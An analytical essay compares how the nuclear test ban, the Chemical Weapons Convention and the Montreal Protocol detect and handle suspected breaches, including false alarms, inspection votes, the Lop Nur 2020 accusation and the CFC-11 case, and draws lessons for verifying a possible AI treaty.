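Accounts of plutonium or chips can reveal a problem only at sites a state has declared. A secret nuclear test or a hidden store of nerve gas could be anywhere, so the treaties that ban them provide for inspections of undeclared sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, and a council of members would have to approve each inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of a similar council votes to stop it.

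### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the test ban, already runs most of the planned monitoring network. In February 2026, 307 of an eventual 337 facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound travelling through the oceans, infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear, and radionuclide stations check the air for radioactive dust and gas.

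The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, where software matches signals from several stations and estimates where and when they began. Analysts then check the results and list tens of thousands of events a year, almost all of them earthquakes or mine blasts. If they listed 30,000 a year and mistook one in a thousand for a possible test, they would have a false alarm about every twelve days.

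Physical differences between earthquakes and explosions keep the number of false alarms down. Nobody can bury a bomb ten kilometres deep, so an event clearly deeper than that is an earthquake. Shallow earthquakes and explosions produce different waves. An explosion pushes the rock outwards on all sides, which makes strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which makes stronger shear waves and stronger slow waves along the surface.

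Mine blasts are harder to rule out because they are explosions. But mining companies usually fire many small charges a fraction of a second apart, near the surface at known mines, which leaves a regular pattern in the signal. Radioactive xenon in the air would be much better evidence of a nuclear test, though reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release it too. The data centre screens out events that look natural, and governments judge whether any of the rest were nuclear tests.

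The main published figure for the network's performance is that it can detect a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere, which CTBTO (2026) compares to 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six tests that North Korea declared. At former test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with old ones, it may detect explosions of a few tons, according to a 2020 report cited by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no clear violation of any test-ban treaty and no known major failure of the network. However, that record would not include tests too small to detect, and none of these figures is a false-alarm rate.

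Lowering the threshold would quickly add false alarms, because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. A 500-tonne explosion in hard rock produces a magnitude of about 4.2, according to a formula that seismologists use. Judging every event down to magnitude 2.75 would give analysts about 30 times as many earthquakes to rule out, and many of the signals would reach too few stations for the comparison of waves to work.

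### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997, while the network was still under construction, seismic stations recorded an event of magnitude about 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had noticed activity there that summer, and early estimates placed the event close to the test site. American officials suspected a secret test and asked Moscow for an explanation, and the Russians replied that it was an earthquake. The Washington Times made the suspicion public on 28 August.

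Using readings from more stations, seismologists revised the event's location to the floor of the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. Its shear waves were as strong as those of an earthquake, and seismologists found a smaller aftershock from the same area a few hours later. In early November, after a panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence, the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear.

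The government took about eleven weeks to withdraw its suspicion, although seismologists outside it had doubted the claim well before then. Part of the trouble was that the seismic signal and the activity at the test site seemed to confirm each other. But if crews were working at the site for a third of the summer, an earthquake had a one-in-three chance of coinciding with visible activity there, so the activity was weak evidence of a test.

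Nobody imposed sanctions, and the main damage was political. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, before his government had withdrawn the suspicion, and opponents could point to the confusion as proof that nobody could verify a test ban. Supporters could equally argue that the network had passed its first public test. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, though it had many other reasons. No inspector visited the site, because more data from distant stations were enough to clear Russia.

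### Lop Nur, 2020

More data did not settle the American accusation against China. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the signal. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified.

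The same day, the CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna quoted the reply in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). A ministry spokesman in Beijing called the accusation an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests.

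On 17 February, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the event had occurred at 9:18 GMT with a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at that time, but said they were far too weak for their cause to be determined with confidence from these data alone. ThePrint reported that the signals came from one station, in Kazakhstan. Two days later the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR said that it had also found a small signal. Its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

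Magnitude alone does not show what the event was. By the formula for hard rock, an event of magnitude 2.75 could be an explosion of about 5 tonnes in solid rock. It could also be a hidden test of 100 to 200 tonnes, because decoupling in rock cuts an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 study by the American National Academies that Liang cites. Or it could be an earthquake. The CTBTO's published coordinates put its two events almost 60 km apart, which would be odd for a single explosion, but positions for such weak signals are rough.

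The two CTBTO statements are consistent, since the network can record an event without being able to identify it. But each government could use the one that suited it. China's denial relied on the earlier statement and, as the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP (2026) points out, did not comment on the recorded events. The absence of an alarm rules out only breaches large enough to trigger one.

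The outside checks were done less than two weeks after the accusation, which itself came more than five and a half years after the event. By then, any short-lived radioactive gas would have long since decayed. VCDNP notes that the CTBTO cannot investigate further without inspections and formal consultations, and that the delay makes investigating even harder. So nobody knows whether this was a false alarm.

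The harm is also hard to separate from what Washington already wanted, because a government that has already decided to end its restraint will care little about how weak a signal is. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) on 17 February, noted that no other government had confirmed the allegation.

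### Thirty votes for an inspection

The treaty has a procedure for disputes like this one, but no state can use it until the treaty takes effect. That requires ratification by 44 specific states. Although 178 states have ratified the treaty, nine of the 44 have not, including the United States and China. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), a state that suspected a secret test would have two options.

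A state that suspected a violation could ask the other state for an explanation. If it asked directly, the other state would have to answer within 48 hours. If it asked through the 51-member Executive Council, the exchange would take up to four days, because the Council would have a day to pass on the question and another day to return the answer.

Or the state could request an inspection, with or without asking for an explanation beforehand. It would have to base the request on the network's data or on technical intelligence such as satellite images, so an informant's report would not be enough. The steps would then be:

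- within 6 hours, the head of the organisation tells the suspected state, which has 72 hours to explain itself;
- within 96 hours of the request, the Council votes, and the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members vote for it;
- within six days of the request, the inspectors reach the suspected state's border.

Even if a state used both options in turn, inspectors could arrive ten days after the original question. That is quick enough even for the AI pause in Gan's model, where each month of delay shortened cooperation by about four months. But the Council might have less than a day to study the suspected state's answer before voting.

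Thirty votes are hard to collect. An abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against, and the accusing and accused states may speak but not vote. Seats are divided among six regional groups. The three largest have 29 between them, so even if all their members voted together, they would need a vote from a fourth group.

Once an inspection begins, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of its approval, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote to stop it. It can last up to 60 days, and a majority can extend it by up to 70 more. The treaty's protocol limits the search to one continuous area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across. If the positions of the 2020 events are right, a single inspection could not have covered both.

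The United States would probably have failed to get its 30 votes in 2020. Its evidence would have been two events that the network could not interpret, and members would have heard China's denial before they voted. Without the votes, China would have avoided a search of its test site that could have lasted four months, whether it had cheated by testing or the event was an earthquake.

### Thirty-one votes against one

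Clarification is slower under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the test ban, but inspection is much harder to stop. A state has ten days to answer a question about its compliance, compared with 48 hours under the test ban. If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council can appoint experts to examine the available information. After 60 days without a solution, the accuser can call for a special session of all members.

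These deadlines do not guarantee a quick resolution. *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), from the OPCW, the Hague organisation that carries out the convention, concerns a joint request for clarification that France and other states made on 5 March 2026. France sent the Council another note about the request on 4 May, 60 days later.

A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse, though it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Council has 12 hours to block the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

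The Council has 41 members, so 31 would have to vote to stop a challenge inspection. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the Council approved a decision against Syria over its chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Those 29 votes would not have been enough to block a challenge inspection.

| | Test ban | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft AI treaty |
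|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a query | 48 hours | 10 days | 5 days |
| Council | 51 members | 41 members | United States and China at first |
| When an inspection goes ahead | at least 30 vote for it | fewer than 31 vote against it | every member consents |
| Status | not in force | in force, never used | proposal |

Abstentions therefore help the accused under the test ban and the accuser under the chemical convention. If 40% of a council supported an inspection, 30% opposed it and 30% abstained, the request would fail under the test ban and succeed under the chemical convention. Inspections are easier to block under the MIRI draft than under either treaty, because a single vote can stop one.

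### What a vote can and cannot filter

A vote is a kind of confirmation check. It can spare honest states a visit, but it can also leave real breaches uninspected. Suppose, as in the first example of real and false alarms, that 29 of 100 requests concern real breaches. Suppose also that the council approves 80% of those and 30% of the rest. Inspectors then make about 44 visits, about half of them to states that cheated, and miss six breaches. If nobody blocks a request, inspectors make 100 visits, covering all 29 states that cheated and 71 honest ones.

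That benefit depends on members voting on the evidence. If they voted with their allies and approved half of the requests whatever the facts, half of the cheats would escape inspection, and 71% of inspections would still be of honest states. Council members also have little evidence that the accuser lacks. They see the same seismic readings, plus the accused state's explanation, so a faulty reading would mislead all of them. Inspectors can gather new evidence, but only if the vote allows an inspection.

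The difference between the rules makes sense because an unnecessary inspection would be more disruptive under the test ban. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours and covers one site, while a test-ban inspection could take up to 130 days and search a military area the size of a large city. The test ban's alarms also come from instruments that pick up tens of thousands of natural events a year, so some filter is necessary.

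Delaying an inspection does more harm in a chemical case than in a nuclear one. A state can clear out a laboratory in a few days, but it cannot remove the fractured rock under a test site, where aftershocks and leaking gas may continue for weeks. A hidden AI cluster is more like the laboratory, because a crew with trucks could move the chips overnight. An AI treaty that copied the test ban's four-day period for a majority vote on inspection would give a violator time to remove the chips.

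The chemical convention also discourages false accusations through a review after the inspection. The Council decides whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and if so, considers making it pay some of the cost. An honest mistake should carry no penalty, though it would still embarrass the accuser.

### Why nobody has asked

In the convention's first 28 years, no member requested a challenge inspection or used the separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). That still appears to be true in December 2026. The organisation's staff cannot start either process, and in autumn 2025 OPCW reminded members that only they can act on an allegation (OPCW, 2025).

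Members instead asked for special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain, which the organisation arranged case by case. A government that wants its own poisoning case investigated, for example, can invite inspectors without accusing anyone of hiding weapons.

The most likely reason nobody has used this right is that an accuser has a lot to lose if inspectors find nothing. Let *p* be the chance that they find proof, *B* the benefit of finding it, and *C* the harm to the accuser if they don't. A request is worthwhile only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *p* is 29%, the harm must be less than about 40% of the benefit. And *p* is smaller than the chance that the other state cheated, since a state that cheated may have removed the evidence. Some officials and analysts warned years ago that a right nobody used would lose its power to deter. It may also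 have become harder to use, because after so long without a request, a new one will look like an extraordinary accusation, however politely worded.

The dispute over Sudan fits this explanation. The United States determined in April 2025 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and imposed sanctions, adding more in June 2026. In July, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026), it demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors. It could have requested a challenge inspection, which would have gone ahead unless 31 Council members voted against it, but it does not appear to have done so. Inspectors who arrived two years after an attack might well find nothing, and Sudan would present that as proof that the sanctions were unjustified.

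Chlorine, one of the suspected weapons, also purifies drinking water, so a stock of it proves little by itself. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) describes a report by former OPCW officials who interviewed eight witnesses. The officials found the witnesses' accounts of exposure to toxic chemicals credible, but did not identify a substance or conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons.

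Members turned to clarification instead. At the annual conference in November 2026, the organisation's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said that they had asked Sudan for explanations under Article IX, and she regretted that her staff had not received enough detail. She also said that no state had supplied detailed information, which the Sudanese state agency's account, SUNA's *OIAC* (2026), presents as a lack of evidence against Sudan. Sudan has set up its own inquiry. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain asked Sudan to finish the inquiry and share the findings in full with the organisation. The United States had already told the Council that such an inquiry could not replace independent inspection. Consultation can calm a dispute, but it can hardly separate honest states from cheats if only the suspected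 state examines the evidence.

Inspections also face practical obstacles. In May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the organisation where inspection teams could enter the country, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, and planned to pause operations in December.

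States that don't request an inspection may act on their own judgement. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. With 12 hours' notice, inspectors might have reached Syria within that week, though Syria could have obstructed them. Inspecting a wrongly chosen site would have done far less harm than bombing it.

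### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides had other disagreements, but they failed to resolve this one, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

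Daley stresses that neither number came from a seismologist, and some arithmetic shows why no seismologist could have supplied one. Suppose 70 events a year in the Soviet Union looked suspicious, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked events at random. Three inspections would have a 4% chance of reaching the test, and seven would have a 10% chance. If five of the 70 were tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 20% and 42%. Better seismology would raise all these figures by shortening the list of suspicious events.

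Whether 20% is enough depends on how much a government fears what the other side could learn from a few secret tests, and on what the other side would lose if caught. For Moscow, every inspection of an earthquake was a false alarm that let foreigners look around. A quota therefore also sets how many false alarms the inspected state agrees to tolerate, and an honest state would have had to accept up to seven a year instead of three.

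Better instruments shifted the argument but did not end it. The 2012 study by the National Academies found that tests below 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield devices, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help it improve more advanced designs. Governments may disagree about whether undetected tests of that size are acceptable or a reason to stay out of the treaty. Daley describes the same split over decoupling, with opponents of a ban assuming that hiding a test would be easy and supporters assuming that it would be hard. The geology was consistent with both assumptions.

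Scientists had spent two decades jointly developing and testing the methods used in the 1996 treaty's monitoring network, often when their governments were not close to an agreement. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, in cycles short enough to keep up with the technology. These tests could show how often each signal is misleading, but governments would still have to choose how many inspections to allow.

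The MIRI draft would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If 50 buildings in a country looked from outside as if they might hide a cluster, and one did, inspecting 20 of them at random would give a 40% chance of reaching the secret site that year. With 1,000 such buildings, the chance would be 2%.

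## The ozone treaty: frequent breaches handled by a committee

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, but members of the Montreal Protocol deal with suspected breaches every year. The 1987 treaty has 198 members, which agreed to give up gases that damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere. They phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) first. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are still being phased out, and developing countries have cut their use to about 36% of the treaty's baseline. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members also cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been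 phased out.

### From a form to a decision

The compliance signal is each government's own report of how much of each gas the country produced, imported and exported in a calendar year. The report is due by 30 September of the following year. Staff at the Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi compare the country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) with its limit. If consumption is over the limit and no exemption explains the excess, they write to the government, which has three months to correct or explain the figures.

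The case goes to the Implementation Committee, ten parties elected by the rest, only after that. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance Procedure* describes the Committee's job as gathering information and making recommendations. The Committee can ask for documents, invite the government to a meeting or work out a plan of action with yearly targets. The annual meeting of all parties makes the decision. In November 2025 it adopted all nine of the Committee's proposals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

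A government can also report itself or another party to the Secretariat. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) requires a complaint about another party to include supporting information, and gives the Secretariat two weeks to send that party a copy. The written procedure has only 16 paragraphs, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Primer for Members* (2024) explains that the Committee relies heavily on custom for the rest. The Committee may gather information inside a country only if the government invites it, and a Secretariat official said in July 2026 that he knew of no case in which it had done so.

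Politics affects the Committee. Five of its ten seats for 2026 stayed empty until the parties held an extraordinary meeting in July (Ozone Secretariat, 2026).

### What happened to one year's flags

For 2024, the latest year with nearly complete data, 28 of the 198 parties missed the reporting deadline, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). A month later only Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe had still not reported, and the parties declared those four in breach of their duty to report. All but Armenia had sent their data by the following July, and their data showed they had kept to their limits. Eight parties had left cells blank on their forms, and all eight said they had meant zero.

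In October 2025 the Secretariat counted 16 parties that appeared to have exceeded a limit. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) also accounts for 16 cases from the 2024 data, though the two lists differ slightly because Cabo Verde reported too late for the first one. By July 2026 the 16 stood as follows:

| State of the case | Parties | Number |
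|---|---|---|
| Corrected data showed compliance | Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda, Zambia | 6 |
| A corrected baseline showed compliance | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Morocco | 2 |
| Still open or postponed | Cabo Verde, Guinea, Mali, Saint Lucia | 4 |
| Over the limit, plan of action submitted | Israel, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 2 |
| Over the limit, no plan yet | Tajikistan | 1 |
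| Over the limit, trade suspended | North Korea | 1 |

At least half of the alarms were therefore false. Between a quarter and a half were real, depending on how the open cases end. This share is close to the 29% in the first worked example of real and false alarms.

The table also gives a rough false-alarm rate, which is not yet available for any AI proposal. Eight false alarms among about 190 complying parties is about 4% per party per year. If errors in different countries are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is over 99.9%, yet the treaty remains in force.

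None of the eight wrongly flagged countries is a major producer of these gases. In an AI treaty too, members with hardly any chips could cause most of the false alarms if they kept poor records. But mistakes by large countries matter more. Brazil lowered its HFC figure for 2022 by 10.3 million tonnes (measured as the carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming) after finding that companies had not used some export licences. That correction is about 225 times the total HFC consumption of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2024.

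By mid-July 2026, 113 parties had reported their 2025 data. Eight appeared to be over a limit, and three of those had corrected their figures.

Zambia's case shows how long an honest mistake can take to clear up. It reported HFC consumption for 2024 that was 67% over its limit. The Secretariat asked for an explanation in July 2025, and in October Zambia blamed a typing error. It then sent new figures, which were still over the limit, and in November the parties formally declared it in breach. In March 2026 Zambia explained that officials had counted refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and again as their ingredients. It checked the corrected figures against customs records, and they were within the limit. The Committee closed the case in July.

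### When the limit itself is wrong

For HFCs, a developing country's limit depends on a baseline calculated partly from its consumption in three earlier years, so an error in the baseline moves the threshold for an alarm. Morocco's customs codes had lumped blends of gases together, and correcting this raised its baseline by 42%. Officials in Bosnia and Herzegovina recorded a 2022 shipment under 2023 because it cleared customs late.

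Errors can also hide a breach. Officials in Belize had misapplied unit conversions, and their figure for 2021 was about ten times too high. Belize found the error itself and asked the parties to cut its baseline by 67%. Until then, it could have consumed about three times its proper limit without being flagged.

A country that has broken its limit has a reason to ask for a higher baseline, so the Committee wants invoices, customs papers or surveys before it agrees to one. Mali, which consumed more than four times its limit in 2024, asked to raise its baseline by 273.5%. It could supply only signed declarations from importers, because conflict had disrupted its records, and the Committee gave it more time. Even with the higher baseline, Mali's 2024 consumption would be about 19% over its limit.

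At four meetings in a row, the Committee turned down Armenia's request for a 56% increase. An Armenian official estimated that 90% of purchases had gone through two online marketplaces in Russia, which left almost no paperwork. The Committee accepted a claim from Guinea, where a fire had destroyed customs records, because importers' reports of their cylinder purchases matched the total. Some members asked why the Committee was treating the two countries differently. Armenia now expects an independent check of its figures in 2027.

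### Plans, warnings and one trade ban

Countries that really are over their limits usually get a plan for returning to compliance. In 2024, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed 82% more HFCs than it was allowed, which it blamed on rebuilding after a volcanic eruption and the growth of tourism. It first proposed returning to compliance in 2034, then offered 2027 after the Committee found that too slow. The new plan allows it to exceed its treaty limit by 42% in 2026, although it had already met the limit in 2025 by restricting imports so tightly that repair companies ran short.

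Israel reported its own breach. A wartime emergency order had lifted import limits for defence and medical equipment, and HCFC consumption reached 4.33 tonnes (weighted by harm to the ozone layer) against a limit of 1.60. In 2025 it fell to 0.47. Under draft decisions on both countries, parties should treat them as members in good standing while they keep to their plans. The drafts also include a warning of stronger measures if they don't.

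North Korea is the only party ever to face those stronger measures. It exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and agreed to a plan in 2020. In 2021 it exceeded the plan's consumption target by 0.03 tonnes out of 58, which it later called a calculation error. In 2023 it consumed 57.76 tonnes against a target of 33.20, and it exceeded its target again in 2024. After three formal warnings and several unanswered letters, the parties suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea in November 2025, six years after the first breach. The ban changed little, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to the country after 2021. North Korea called the ban "wholly unacceptable" but said it would continue to carry out its obligations.

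The parties did not cut off funding in any of the 16 cases. North Korea had already lost its assistance because of separate United Nations sanctions, and says this is why it cannot comply.

### The CFC-11 case

No party reported the largest known breach of recent years. Parties had agreed to end production of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, by 2010. The gas lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so its concentration should have kept falling steadily, but the decline slowed by about half after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, and changes in air circulation can disturb the measurements, but neither seemed to explain the whole slowdown.

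| Event | Date | Estimate (tonnes of CFC-11 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions start to rise | about 2013 | |
| Scientists report the rise | May 2018 | 13,000 ± 5,000 more than before |
| Scientists trace part of it to eastern China | May 2019 | 7,000 ± 3,000 more than in 2008–2012 |
| Emissions fall back | 2019 | 18,000 ± 6,000 less than in 2018 |
| Scientists report the fall | February 2021 | 52,000 ± 10,000 in total for 2019 |

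A team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, found the rise in CFC-11 emissions. *Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer* (Shrestha, 2019) describes it as unexpected. The measurements showed that somebody was probably making CFC-11, most likely in the northern hemisphere, but did not reveal who it was. Like the price in the railway cartel, the atmosphere gives one signal for the whole group.

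Finding a source took another year. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma pick up pollution blown from the mainland. A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol combined the stations' readings with wind models and traced the increase mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. If emissions there had not changed, errors alone would have produced an estimate that high about 1% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence, but the increase the team traced accounted for only about 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because many regions have no station close enough.

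China had begun to respond before then. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. China's environment ministry inspected more than 1,000 companies and said it had found the gas at about ten of them. The ministry doubted that illegal production on that scale could explain the emissions, but it closed illegal workshops and promised more testing laboratories and monitoring stations. The other parties asked their scientific advisers for more information and never formally declared China in breach.

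By 2019, emissions from eastern China were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017, and global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise. Publicity and enforcement probably helped. But emissions of related chemicals in eastern China had dropped one or two years earlier, which suggests production was already falling in 2017 and 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the first scientific report.

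Self-reporting therefore produces many false alarms and can still miss a breach of thousands of tonnes. The parties face a similar problem with HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. KT Press reports concern in November 2026 about a gap between the emissions that countries report and those that scientists infer from air measurements. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries' compliance, has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring.

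### Why the flags did little harm

If each false alarm had a 5% chance of ending the treaty, eight a year would give it a one-in-three chance of collapsing in any given year. The treaty has lasted for decades, so *q*, the chance that a false alarm ends the agreement, must be much lower. The procedure explains much of this. A party flagged for a possible breach receives a letter, and no rule obliges or permits other parties to break their own limits in response. They would also gain little by doing so, since a country that discovers illegal foam factories in China is no safer if it opens some of its own.

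Flagged countries can also get help, which gives them a reason to report their figures honestly. The Fund has approved $2.1 million for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and United Nations staff worked on its plan. That help may become scarcer. The parties agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026 but only $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency had estimated the need at $1.23 billion or more. The Committee's workload is also growing. In July 2025 it needed a two-day meeting for the first time since 2015, the Ozone Secretariat (2025) reports, and its next two meetings also took two days.

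Delay was tolerable because the damage depends on the total amount of gas released. Illegal CFC-11 production went on for years and would have postponed the ozone layer's recovery if it had continued, but stopping it kept the harm small. The producers made money from cheap foam but gained no power to prevent others from responding later.

### Too slow for a race

An AI breach could give the cheat that power, which is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI agreement could work like the ozone treaty. Tajikistan exceeded its HFC limit in 2023 and reported this in October 2024. The Secretariat wrote to it in July 2025, the parties declared it in breach that November, and in July 2026 Tajikistan still had no plan. In Gan's model of a pause between two AI powers, a rival that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader in 12 months, before the annual form was due.

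An AI inspectorate could ask for monthly reports and replies within five days, as the MIRI draft does, but the ozone treaty's slower process also protects honest states. Zambia needed eight months after the Secretariat's first letter to find its double counting. Under a five-day limit, its explanation would have been wrong and its figures would still have looked like cheating.

Money is also a weaker remedy for breaches of an AI agreement. The Multilateral Fund can pay a country to switch refrigerants because a refrigerator works about as well with another gas. A government that wants the most powerful AI in the world has no comparable substitute.

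How long an AI committee could wait for an explanation depends on how many chips are missing. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish seven banned training runs in the three months that the ozone treaty allows for a first reply, while a cluster of 100 would not have finished one. A committee could therefore give a government three months to account for 100 missing chips, but it would need an answer within days if 1,000 were missing.
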